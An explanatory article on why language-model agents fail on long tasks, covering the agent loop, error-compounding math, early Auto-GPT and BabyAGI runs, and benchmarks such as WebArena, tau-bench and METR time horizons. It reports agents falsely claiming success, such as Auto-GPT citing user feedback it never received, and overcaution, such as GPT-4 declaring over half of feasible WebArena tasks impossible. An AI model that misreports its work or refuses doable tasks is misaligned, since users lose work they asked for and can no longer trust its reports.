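# Brittleness of language-model agents on long real-world tasks

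## How a language-model agent works and how small errors add up

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, works through a task by repeatedly choosing an action and reading the result until it stops. Developers use agents to write and test software, search for information, do office work and, in a few trials, run small shops. On benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, agents finish longer jobs with each generation of models. They do worse when left to run something for days or months, where conditions change, other people interfere and nobody grades each answer. An agent is brittle if it does well under ordinary conditions but a small disturbance, or a small mistake of its own, can ruin the whole run.

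*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (February 2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, while capability had improved rapidly. Models with much higher accuracy still behaved differently from one run to the next, did worse when instructions were reworded, and often misjudged when they were likely to succeed. Newer models may do better.

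### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how that loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The same loop could run a shop. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to keep the drinks fridge stocked and to spend no more than $200 on any order.

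1. The software around the model puts together a prompt. It contains standing rules, a list of tools (check stock, email a supplier, place an order) and the shopkeeper's instruction.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces text. In this case the text is a request to run the stock tool for cola.
3. The software runs the tool. The inventory system returns the answer: 6 cans left, with sales of about 12 a day.
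4. The software adds the request and the answer to the end of the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.
5. The model requests an order of 48 cans. The software places the order and adds the supplier's reply to the prompt.
6. The model produces a message to the shopkeeper instead of another tool request: 48 cans will arrive on Thursday. The loop ends.

Nothing in the loop checks that last message. The loop stops whenever the model sends a message without a tool request, so it would also have stopped if the supplier had rejected the order and the model had overlooked the rejection.

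The model also has no memory between steps. Codex resends the entire history with every request, as Bolin explains, so whatever the model wrote at step 2 is still in its input at step 50. If it misread 6 cans as 60, the 60 stays in the text beside the correct figure, and later steps may use either.

Engineers call the software around the model the scaffold (Bolin calls it the "harness"). It supplies the tools, carries out the model's requests, keeps the history and determines when to shorten it. Anyone comparing agents over time has to separate the scaffold's effects from the model's. An agent that orders stock more sensibly than last year's may have a stronger model, or it may just have an ordering tool that blocks duplicate orders.

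### Memory in a long run

The history can grow only until it fills the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can process in one request, counting both input and output. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and a month of stock checks and supplier emails would exceed most context windows.

A larger window has limited benefits. Anthropic describes "context rot", in which a model recalls details less accurately as the text in the window gets longer. It reports this gradual decline in all models, though it is milder in some. Anthropic attributes the decline partly to the models' architecture, which relates every token to every other, so 10,000 tokens make 100 million pairs and 100,000 tokens make 10 billion. It also notes that training texts tend to be short, which gives models less practice with connections across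 long distances.

The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the older part of the history with a summary. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs but drops redundant tool output, then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that a summary can omit a detail that turns out to matter later. In the shop, the summary might record a weekly cola order but omit the supplier's remark that it does not deliver on public holidays. The agent cannot find out what is missing unless the scaffold keeps a full log that the agent can search.

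Agents can also write notes to a file outside the window and read them back later. In Anthropic's example, Claude kept tallies over thousands of game steps while playing Pokémon and resumed its plans from its own notes after each context reset. An agent can also hand part of the job to a sub-agent with an empty window, which returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. All of these methods depend on good choices about what to write down, and the model usually makes those choices. A false note does more damage than a false remark in the history because it stays in the file through every compaction.

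### What goes wrong

Seven kinds of failure come up again and again in long runs. The cases in the right-hand column are invented.

| Failure | What happens | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | The agent repeats the same or equivalent actions without progress | It checks the cola count forty times and orders nothing |
| Lost records of past actions | The agent lacks, or fails to consult, a correct account of what it has done | On Tuesday it orders the cola it already ordered on Monday |
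| Goal drift | The agent gradually departs from its assigned objective | Its job is to make a profit, and it spends weeks polishing a newsletter |
| Failed recovery | The agent misses a mistake, or sees it and leaves the consequences in place | It orders correctly the next week but never cancels the surplus cans |
| Giving in to pressure | Other people talk the agent out of its instructions | Customers complain until every drink is half price |
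| False report of success | The agent states that it has done something it has not done | It reports an order as placed after the supplier refused the card |
| Excessive caution | The agent stops, refuses or asks for permission when it should act | It closes the shop over one missing can |

In this list, an agent has recovered from an error only when it has also dealt with the consequences. An agent that orders too much and then places a correct order has taken a correct next step, but it still has to deal with the surplus that is on its way. One failure can also cause or hide another. A lost record can lead to a double order, and a false report can hide that order from the one person who would have cancelled it. Researchers say an agent has long-term coherence when it avoids such linked failures and acts consistently with its goal, its past decisions and the evidence it has gathered.

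### The arithmetic of a long run

Even an agent that is nearly always right can be a poor bet over a long run. The simplest model of this makes two assumptions. Each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before it, and the agent can never repair an error, so a single wrong step sinks the run. Two steps then both succeed with probability p × p, and n steps with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the run length at which the agent has even odds:

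n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, an agent has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the number rises to about 693. For small error rates, the number of steps is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth lets the agent run about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

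Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same formula for any success rate and draw an optimistic lesson from it. Going from 99% to 99.5% looks like almost nothing on a test of single steps, yet it doubles the run length to 138 steps. Slowing progress on short tests can therefore go together with fast progress on long tasks. They offer the formula as an intuition only, since their own experiments found that accuracy per step changes as a run goes on. (Attempts to predict which tasks an agent can finish use a close relative of it, with a constant failure rate per unit of human working time.)

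If an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but immediately catches and undoes 90% of those errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage. Its chance of completing 100 steps successfully rises from 37% to about 90%. The agent can sustain runs just as long as if it made a tenth as many errors and caught none.

This estimate favors the agent because it assumes every error is equally easy to undo. If 10 of the 100 steps are irreversible, such as payments or emails to customers, the chance of a clean run drops from 90% to 83%, and those ten steps account for more than half of the remaining risk. Even with repair at a fixed rate, the chance of a clean run keeps falling as tasks get longer. At 1,000 steps, an agent that undoes 90% of its errors is back to a 37% chance, compared with about 1 in 23,000 without any repair.

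If an agent can recover from every error, its reliability need not keep falling as a run gets longer. Suppose an agent goes off track in 1% of steps and, while off track, has a 10% chance per step of getting back. Over a long run it is on track about 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11), and that figure is the same at step 1,000 as at step 100. But if some errors are permanent, even at a low rate, the chance of success must eventually fall towards zero as runs get longer.

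### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and a Turing Award winner, has used this arithmetic since 2023 to argue that language models need replacing. He applies it to tokens rather than steps. Today's language models are autoregressive, meaning they generate text one token at a time and use each new token as input for the next. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1−e)^n. LeCun concludes that such models are "doomed" and the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

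In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", and he noted the assumption beside the formula on a slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025). When Fridman asked whether training data might pull a model back towards the truth, LeCun answered that further training can cover perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining prompts are far too numerous and varied to cover. This is a good reason to doubt that e will become tiny everywhere, but it doesn't settle whether a model can recover after an error.

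By April 2026, LeCun's slides no longer included the formula. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) instead objects that agents built on language models go straight from a situation to an action, without being able to predict the action's effect. He proposes that they plan with a world model, a learned predictor of what each action will do. His design also runs that predictor autoregressively, so its errors could accumulate too. The newer objection seems more relevant to agents, but it matters more for some actions than others. An agent in a loop sees the result of each action after taking it, which is good enough for a stock check, but it needs to foresee the result of a large payment before making it.

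Critics usually accept LeCun's algebra but dispute his assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model never recovers. Under these assumptions, with a 1% error rate per token, half of all answers would contain an error after about 70 tokens, and with a 0.1% rate, after about 700, roughly a page of text. Models write coherent texts much longer than that, but this alone does not refute LeCun, since with an error rate of one in a million, it would take about 693,000 tokens for half of all answers to contain an error.

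Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that the error rate is not constant across tokens. Only some 5% to 10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical turns, depend on distant context, and the rest become almost certain as the text builds up. Reliability would then depend on the number of key decisions, k, and not on total length. In a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones, a 1% error rate on the key tokens alone leaves about a 40% chance of a correct result, while LeCun's formula gives almost none. But this only slows the decay unless k grows more slowly than the text, which they assume and have not measured; they describe their work as a synthesis without fitted curves. The assumption may suit an essay, which has a limited number of points to settle, but an agent running a shop has new decisions to make every day.

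Dropping the assumption that errors are independent does not always raise the agent's predicted reliability, either. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves describe how a wrong key token can commit everything after it to a fluent but mistaken line of reasoning. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models this problem with a simple recurrence, not fitted to data, in which each earlier error raises the chance of the next. If the failure rate grows by 1% of its current value at every step, it reaches 2.7 times its starting value by step 100, and p^n overestimates the agent's chance of success.

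The assumption that errors are permanent seems weaker for agents than for plain text. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) still assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error, which is reasonable for a finished sequence of text. But an agent's product is often a file or a database. If the agent runs its tests, sees a failure and fixes the file, it has undone the error as far as the user is concerned.

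### Evidence that would decide it

Miranda proposes measuring success at many lengths to see whether the data fit (1−e)^n or a two-state chain better. In the chain, the system can leave the right track and return to it. If the chain fits better, Miranda proposes comparing a language model working alone with the same model using a checker, such as the proof-checking program Lean. Miranda's post reports no results.

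Success curves can mislead, though. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its tasks and 95% on the other half, and never repairs an error. It completes about 46% of 100-step runs. A constant error rate that matched this result would predict 21% at 200 steps, but the agent would actually complete 41%, because it still finishes most of the easier tasks. Someone who saw only the curve could easily mistake the higher figure for recovery.

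Trajectories, the full records of an agent's steps and their results, are better evidence. Researchers can use them to compare the error rate after a clean history with the rate after a mistake, and to count how many mistakes the agent undoes before they do harm. If the two error rates are equal and the agent undoes almost nothing, LeCun's formula describes the agent well. The comparison is cleaner when researchers plant the mistakes themselves. When Sinha and colleagues did this, models that answered without first reasoning made more errors as the number of planted mistakes in their history increased. Researchers also need to split the count of undone mistakes by type of action, because an agent that fixes every wrong stock figure but no wrong payment could have an excellent average and still put the shop out of business.

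## 2023 and 2024: the first autonomous agents and their loops

On March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the developer Toran Bruce Richards posted Auto-GPT on the code-sharing site GitHub. The program called GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue goals that the user had typed in once. Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, published the simpler BabyAGI at about the same time. According to *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* (Kahn, 2023), Nakajima first wanted GPT-4 to run a company by itself, then realized that the program worked better as an agent for separate tasks. Users tried the two programs on sales prospecting, product research, podcast preparation and software development.

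### How the two programs split up a goal

An Auto-GPT user gave the agent a role and up to five goals. At every step the model wrote its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of the plan, followed by one command, such as a web search. The scaffold ran the command and called the model again. The subtasks existed only in the plan, and the model wrote a new plan at every step.

BabyAGI kept an actual list. Nakajima told Fast Company Middle East that the design copied his own working day, in which he starts on the first item, adds items as they come up and reorders the list at night. The program repeated four steps:

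1. Take the first task off the list.
2. Have the model carry it out, and store the result in a database.
3. Have the model write new tasks, based on the result and the overall objective.
4. Have the model put the list in order of priority, then return to step 1.

The README of *babyagi* calls this "an infinite loop", which was literally true because no step checked whether the agent had met its objective. If every completed task adds three new ones, a list that starts with one task has 21 after ten rounds. Nakajima's original version also couldn't act on the world. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Given the task of phoning a supplier, it could only write text about the call, which the database would then store as the result.

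### What happened when people ran them

Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware asked BabyAGI for five how-to articles about Windows 11. The agent listed its topics and wrote the first article. Then it kept replacing the list and starting again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier, and Piltch had to stop it manually.

Auto-GPT did finish one of Piltch's jobs, a three-page website for an invented company, after 45 minutes and dozens of steps. But the privacy policy listed personal data that the company might collect, although Piltch had specified that it collects none. In another session the agent gave itself the subtask of testing a draft tutorial on a group of users, which it had no means of doing. About ten seconds after Piltch approved the step, the agent reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received", although the text had barely changed.

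The programmer Dan Corin published logs from the same month in *Auto-GPT*, a post on the blog Thought Eddies. An agent assigned to choose investments kept trying to download one Forbes article, even after Corin told it to look for mutual funds. When restarted from scratch, it wrote a five-point plan and then chose the command "do_nothing". Corin asked for some stocks worth buying, and it repeated the plan and the command. The forum post *AutoGPT stuck in brainstorming* describes an advertising agent for a nonprofit, running on the older GPT-3.5, that repeated its research or brainstorming step more than 20 times in a row.

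These anecdotes can't show how often the agents failed, but they describe the same kind of failure. Two weeks after Auto-GPT's release, Xiao (2023) argued in *Auto-GPT Unmasked* that the agent had only a few commands and that GPT-4 was not good enough at breaking a problem down into them. It also tended to solve the same subproblem again without recognizing it. Xiao estimated that a small task took about 50 steps and cost $14.40, assuming that each step filled the model's 8,000-token window. The agent could not save a working procedure, so a second, nearly identical task would cost another $14.40.

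The logs are evidence of another cause. BabyAGI's list was its main record of the remaining work, and the model could overwrite it on every round. In Corin's runs, the prompt probably changed so little after a failed command that the model's most likely next command was the same one.

Using a better model greatly improved agents' success rates. In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, Yang, Yue and He (2023) tested several models in the same Auto-GPT-style scaffold on 134 text-based household games, with tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop. GPT-4 succeeded in 48.5% of the games and GPT-3.5 in 7.5%. On 50 simulated shopping tasks the gap was smaller, with GPT-4 at 24% and GPT-3.5 at 12%. Changing the scaffold had mixed effects. When Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4 five suggestions from a small model trained on shopping, its success rate rose to 32%, a gain of only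 four correct purchases. In the household games, a single suggestion per step lowered GPT-3.5's success rate from 7.5% to 3%.

### WebArena and GAIA

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a software-development site and a store's management system, and wrote 812 tasks for them. One task is to find Pittsburgh's art museums, plan a route between them and add it to a project's README file. Programs checked the agent's answer or the state of the website afterwards. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Five computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170 tasks, taking an average of 110 seconds per task.

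GPT-4's most common mistake in WebArena was giving up. The instructions told the agent to stop if a task was impossible, and GPT-4 declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. Removing that instruction raised its overall score from 11.70% to 14.41% but lowered the share of impossible tasks it recognized from 78% to 44%. GPT-3.5 was more prone to make up answers, repeat invalid actions or run out of steps, so the stronger model seems to have looped less and been too cautious more often. GPT-4 was also inconsistent between similar tasks. Most tasks were variants of a template, and GPT-4 solved every variant of only four of the 61 templates examined.

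By October 2025, researchers often used WebArena-Lite, a cleaned-up set of 165 tasks, instead of the original WebArena. *WebATLAS* (2025) justifies the switch by saying that many of the original tasks are impossible, and cites the human score of 78%. That score is weak evidence that the tasks are impossible, since Zhou and colleagues traced half of the human failures to misread instructions and incomplete work. Scores on WebArena-Lite are not comparable with the 14% reported on the original set in 2023.

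*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests research rather than website work. It has 466 questions, each with one short, checkable answer, such as the enrollment of a particular clinical trial. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps, Level 2 questions need roughly five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking from 6 minutes for the simplest to 17 minutes for the hardest. GPT-4 answered 15% correctly when a person chose its plugins (add-on tools) for each question.

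Auto-GPT, which chose its own tools, did much worse with the same model. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) reports that Auto-GPT correctly answered 15 of GAIA's 300 private test questions (5%), 14 of them at Level 1. GPT-4 with no tools correctly answered 12 (4%), so Auto-GPT's loop and web access gained it three questions. Mialon and colleagues suspected that its prompts and settings were partly to blame for the low score.

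Two years later the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 64.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, on the 165 GAIA questions whose answers are public. The run cost $666. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% for $122 with a high reasoning setting. Without that setting, and in a different scaffold, it scored 37%. Because both the setting and the scaffold changed, these figures don't show how much each contributed to the difference. GPT-4.1 scored about 50% in both scaffolds.

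### τ-bench and the measure pass^k

A company that puts an agent on its help desk needs it to handle the same request correctly every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests this. The agent handles customer service for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), using a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. A second language model plays the customer, following hidden instructions that allow only one correct outcome. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state and checks that the agent gave the customer the required information. An agent could still pass despite poor conduct, for example by processing the right return without asking the customer to confirm it.

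The best model, GPT-4o, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the shop tasks and 35.2% of those at the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues reported no human score.

They also introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts at one task succeed, averaged over the tasks. Programmers were already using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits a problem where a checker can pick out the good attempt, but a customer with a wrongly canceled flight gets no benefit from seven other attempts that would have gone well. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

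pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 attempts has a pass^8 of 9/45, or 20%, on that task.

An average success rate says little about pass^8. Suppose three agents each face the same ten tasks and each succeed 60% of the time overall:

| Agent | Success rate on each task | Average | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all ten | 60% | 1.7% |
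| B | 100% on six, 0% on four | 60% | 60% |
| C | 100% on two, 60% on six, 20% on two | 60% | 21% |

Agent A's figure is 0.6 to the eighth power, the same arithmetic as the p^n model, with whole attempts in place of steps. Agent B fails just as often, but always on the same four tasks, so a shop could send those kinds of request to a person and leave the rest to B. Agent A can fail on any kind of request. But if a reliable checker exists and failed attempts do no harm, A is better, because at least one of its eight attempts at a task succeeds 99.9% of the time, while B never solves its four hard tasks.

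GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. It would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had been equally likely to fail on every task, and 61% if it had always passed some tasks and always failed the rest. GPT-4o therefore resembled agent C in that it completed some tasks reliably, but on many others the result varied from one attempt to the next.

Yao and colleagues also read 36 failed shop conversations. In 55% of them, the agent gave wrong information or made the right kind of tool call with a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp. In 25% it broke or misunderstood a rule, and in 19% it completed only part of a request, such as correcting the address on one order when the customer wanted it corrected on all of them. Looping was not one of the categories, but the test capped each conversation at 30 actions, which left little room for the endless runs of 2023.

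τ-bench was still in use in 2026, but researchers had found serious faults in it. As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* notes, 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors such as wrong answer keys or ambiguous instructions. A wrong key can make a good agent fail a task every time, so it may look like agent B when the fault lies with the test. The paper therefore used only the 26 sound tasks, and ran each five times. It scored consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. This gives 1 to agent B and 0.04 to agent A. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. The slight overall gain in reliability came mainly from τ-bench, with hardly any on GAIA.

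A successor to the test, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which both the agent and the customer can use tools, much as a caller to technical support has to change settings on their own phone (*MUA-RL*, 2025). *CAST* (August 2026) uses pass^k on both τ-bench and τ-trait, an extension with more varied customer personalities and a telehealth setting.

### TheAgentCompany and expectations at the end of 2024

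In December 2024, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues) tested agents in a simulated small software company, where they browsed internal websites, wrote code, ran programs and messaged colleagues played by language models. A script awarded partial credit at checkpoints. In a later revision of the paper, the best agent completed 30% of the tasks without help. Xu and colleagues concluded that agents could do many of the simpler tasks, but that long and difficult ones remained out of reach. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) built a new benchmark on the same environment, with a much larger set of tools, because the environment was closer to real applications than other tests were.

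At the end of 2024, it was still unclear whether larger models alone would stop agents from looping. Piltch had predicted in 2023 that agents would get better as language models did, and the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in the household games supported this. LeCun expected looping to continue unless the models were redesigned. The researchers who built the benchmarks mostly wanted changes to the system around the model as well. Zhou and colleagues suspected that agents could not explore or recover from failure, and suggested giving them a memory of strategies that had worked. Yao and colleagues called for more sophisticated agent designs, though one simple addition, a tool that let the model write down its thinking, had not improved scores in their tests.

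OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model solved 95% of the company's coding interview questions at least once in 100 attempts. However, on tasks that required it to set up and run software by itself, it failed all 100 trials, though it completed some substeps.

Most of these tests were also short. The WebArena tasks took people less than two minutes on average, the hardest GAIA questions took about 17 minutes, and τ-bench capped every conversation at 30 actions. An agent that no longer looped within 30 actions might still loop within 3,000. Until 2025, researchers did not systematically measure agents by the length of the tasks they could finish.

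## 2025: measuring agents by the length of the tasks they finish

In March 2025 the research organization METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) proposed a common scale for old and new agents. A score of 14% on WebArena does not predict how an agent would do on GAIA, and benchmarks become less useful for comparing agents once agents solve most of their tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures tasks by the time skilled people need to complete them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

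### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks from three collections, all of which a program can score automatically.

| Collection | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples (56 minutes) |
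| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Write a fast program for a graphics chip that computes running totals |

Most of the human times come from contractors with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They had the same tools as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for being faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 30 and 120 minutes give a length of 60 minutes. METR left out failed attempts, partly because some contractors had given up for reasons that would not apply to a model, such as boredom. This probably makes the longest tasks look shorter than they are, since contractors often failed more than half of their attempts at them. For RE-Bench, METR set the length at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked about that long.

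Each agent then attempted each task about eight times. Most models ran in the same basic scaffold, which let them run Python code and type commands. METR then fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log2(h / t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the human time for the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by about 0.55. At the 80% horizon, p is 0.8 and the left-hand side is 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

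METR derives the 80% horizon from a fitted curve with a single slope, rather than measuring it separately. If an agent improves only on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the agent does no worse on any task.

### The first results

In the first published figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes for 50% success and 15 minutes for 80%. The 50% horizon was about 9 minutes for a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1. Across models released since 2019, the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months (212 days in the first figures, 207 in a later version of the paper), and the 80% horizon had grown at nearly the same rate. Extending the trend, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach tasks of 167 hours, a working month, between mid-2028 and mid-2030 (80% interval), or earlier if the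 faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

Horizons grew faster than the seven-month trend during the rest of 2025. METR estimated 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, then 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Claude Opus 4.5 followed at 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly five times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released nine months earlier. Doubling every seven months would have given about 2.4 times. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours, because METR had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. It moved to a larger set of tasks in 2026.

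Some critics thought the estimates were fragile from the start. *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from just 14 samples. It notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four. The logistic curve cannot drop that suddenly, so it crossed 50% at 59 minutes, even though the agent completed most of the one-to-two-hour tasks. A few different tasks of these lengths could have moved the result considerably, but would have affected the seven-month doubling much less, because it covers tasks from seconds to hours.

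### Why horizons grew

Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. They read 31 failed runs by the GPT-4 agent and 32 by o1. Over a third of GPT-4's failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of o1's. This was the first sizable evidence on whether newer models would stop looping, a question left open at the end of 2024.

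However, the two models did not use the same scaffold. GPT-4 proposed one command at a time, and its scaffold ran it. METR gave o1 a different scaffold because o1 seemed to struggle with tools and with feedback from its environment. In that scaffold, o1 proposed six commands and scored them, and the software ran the highest-scoring one. Choosing among six commands could break a loop even if o1 was no better than GPT-4 at noticing that it was in one.

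A comparison of two models in the same scaffold is more convincing, though it covers only one run of each. GPT-4 Turbo put a misplaced backslash in a Python file, tried many times to fix the error and gave up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also failed at several small edits, but then rewrote the whole file and succeeded.

Half of o1's failures came from abandoning a task too early, for instance by submitting an answer before reading all the relevant files. The share for GPT-4 was a quarter. These are shares of failures, and o1 failed less, so it did not necessarily give up more often overall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1's failures came on harder tasks, or that early abandonment was a quirk of o1.

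Other weaknesses persisted in every model tested. Agents had trouble telling whether a solution was right when they had no tests or other easy way to check it. They also tended to guess before looking things up. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file that documented a software interface, but agents typically invented commands for the interface and opened the file only after an error.

### What a horizon is not

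A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes this distinction. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in half an hour. It might also run for many hours without finishing any task.

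METR treats a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. Running a shop for a month is harder to classify. Most of its decisions take a person a few minutes, but each one depends on earlier orders, prices and promises. A time horizon of several hours therefore doesn't show that an agent can run the shop for an afternoon, or that it can't run it for a month.

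The skilled contractors METR compares agents with are also new to the project, much like a new hire or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters with issues from one of METR's own code projects. The project's maintainers fixed one bug in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes on a fix that still needed changes before anyone could use it.

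On four issues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If that ratio held generally, a one-hour horizon would correspond to 3 to 12 minutes of work by someone who knows the project, but such a small sample is a rough guide at best. The agents' success on these issues fitted the contractors' times reasonably well and the maintainers' times badly. The agents failed in about 30 attempts to write simple comments in ten files, an issue that took maintainers less than five minutes.

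Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR's July 2025 follow-up found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from very different starting points. For tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software work.

### Ord's constant failure rate

In May 2025 Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve for METR's data. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. The chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

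S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% horizon, acts as the agent's half-life. This is the p^n model with task length measured in human minutes instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

The model predicts every other horizon from the 50% one. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

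T80 = T50 × ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 × T50

By the same calculation, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. GPT-5 would therefore reach 99% success only on tasks of about two minutes. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50%.

If the model is right, it also suggests that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People seemed to follow a different curve. METR's contractors had a 50% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, that would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%. Ord thought they might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but he also warned that the graph combined people of different ability, which would make the decline slower even if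 each person failed at a constant rate.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to METR's estimate of 15. It fits GPT-5 less well. GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but METR estimated about 25, or 0.18 of the 50% horizon. This result alone doesn't refute Ord's model, because METR's 95% interval for the 80% horizon ran from 8 to 65 minutes, which includes 44. But across models, METR's 80% horizon averages about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is also below the 0.32 that Ord's model predicts.

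A likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed all six times in six attempts on only about one task in 64. In this respect GPT-5 resembles agent C from the discussion of pass^k.

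Mixing easy and hard tasks can produce GPT-5's ratio even if Ord is right about each individual task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 22 hours on half of its tasks and 35 minutes on the other half. At 25 minutes it succeeds on 99% of the easy tasks and 61% of the hard ones, an average of 80%. At 137 minutes it succeeds on 93% and 7%, an average of 50%. These two task lengths are GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons. The agent would also complete 39% of eight-hour tasks, compared with 9% for an agent with a single half-life of 137 minutes. Ord had described this effect of mixing tasks in a footnote.

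In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machines survive. It adds one parameter, k, to Ord's model:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, which gives Ord's formula, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. A k of 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which agrees with the contractors' results. Larger models failed less at every length, but their k was no closer to the human value. Hamilton cautioned that the data were thin, especially for older models that failed almost immediately.

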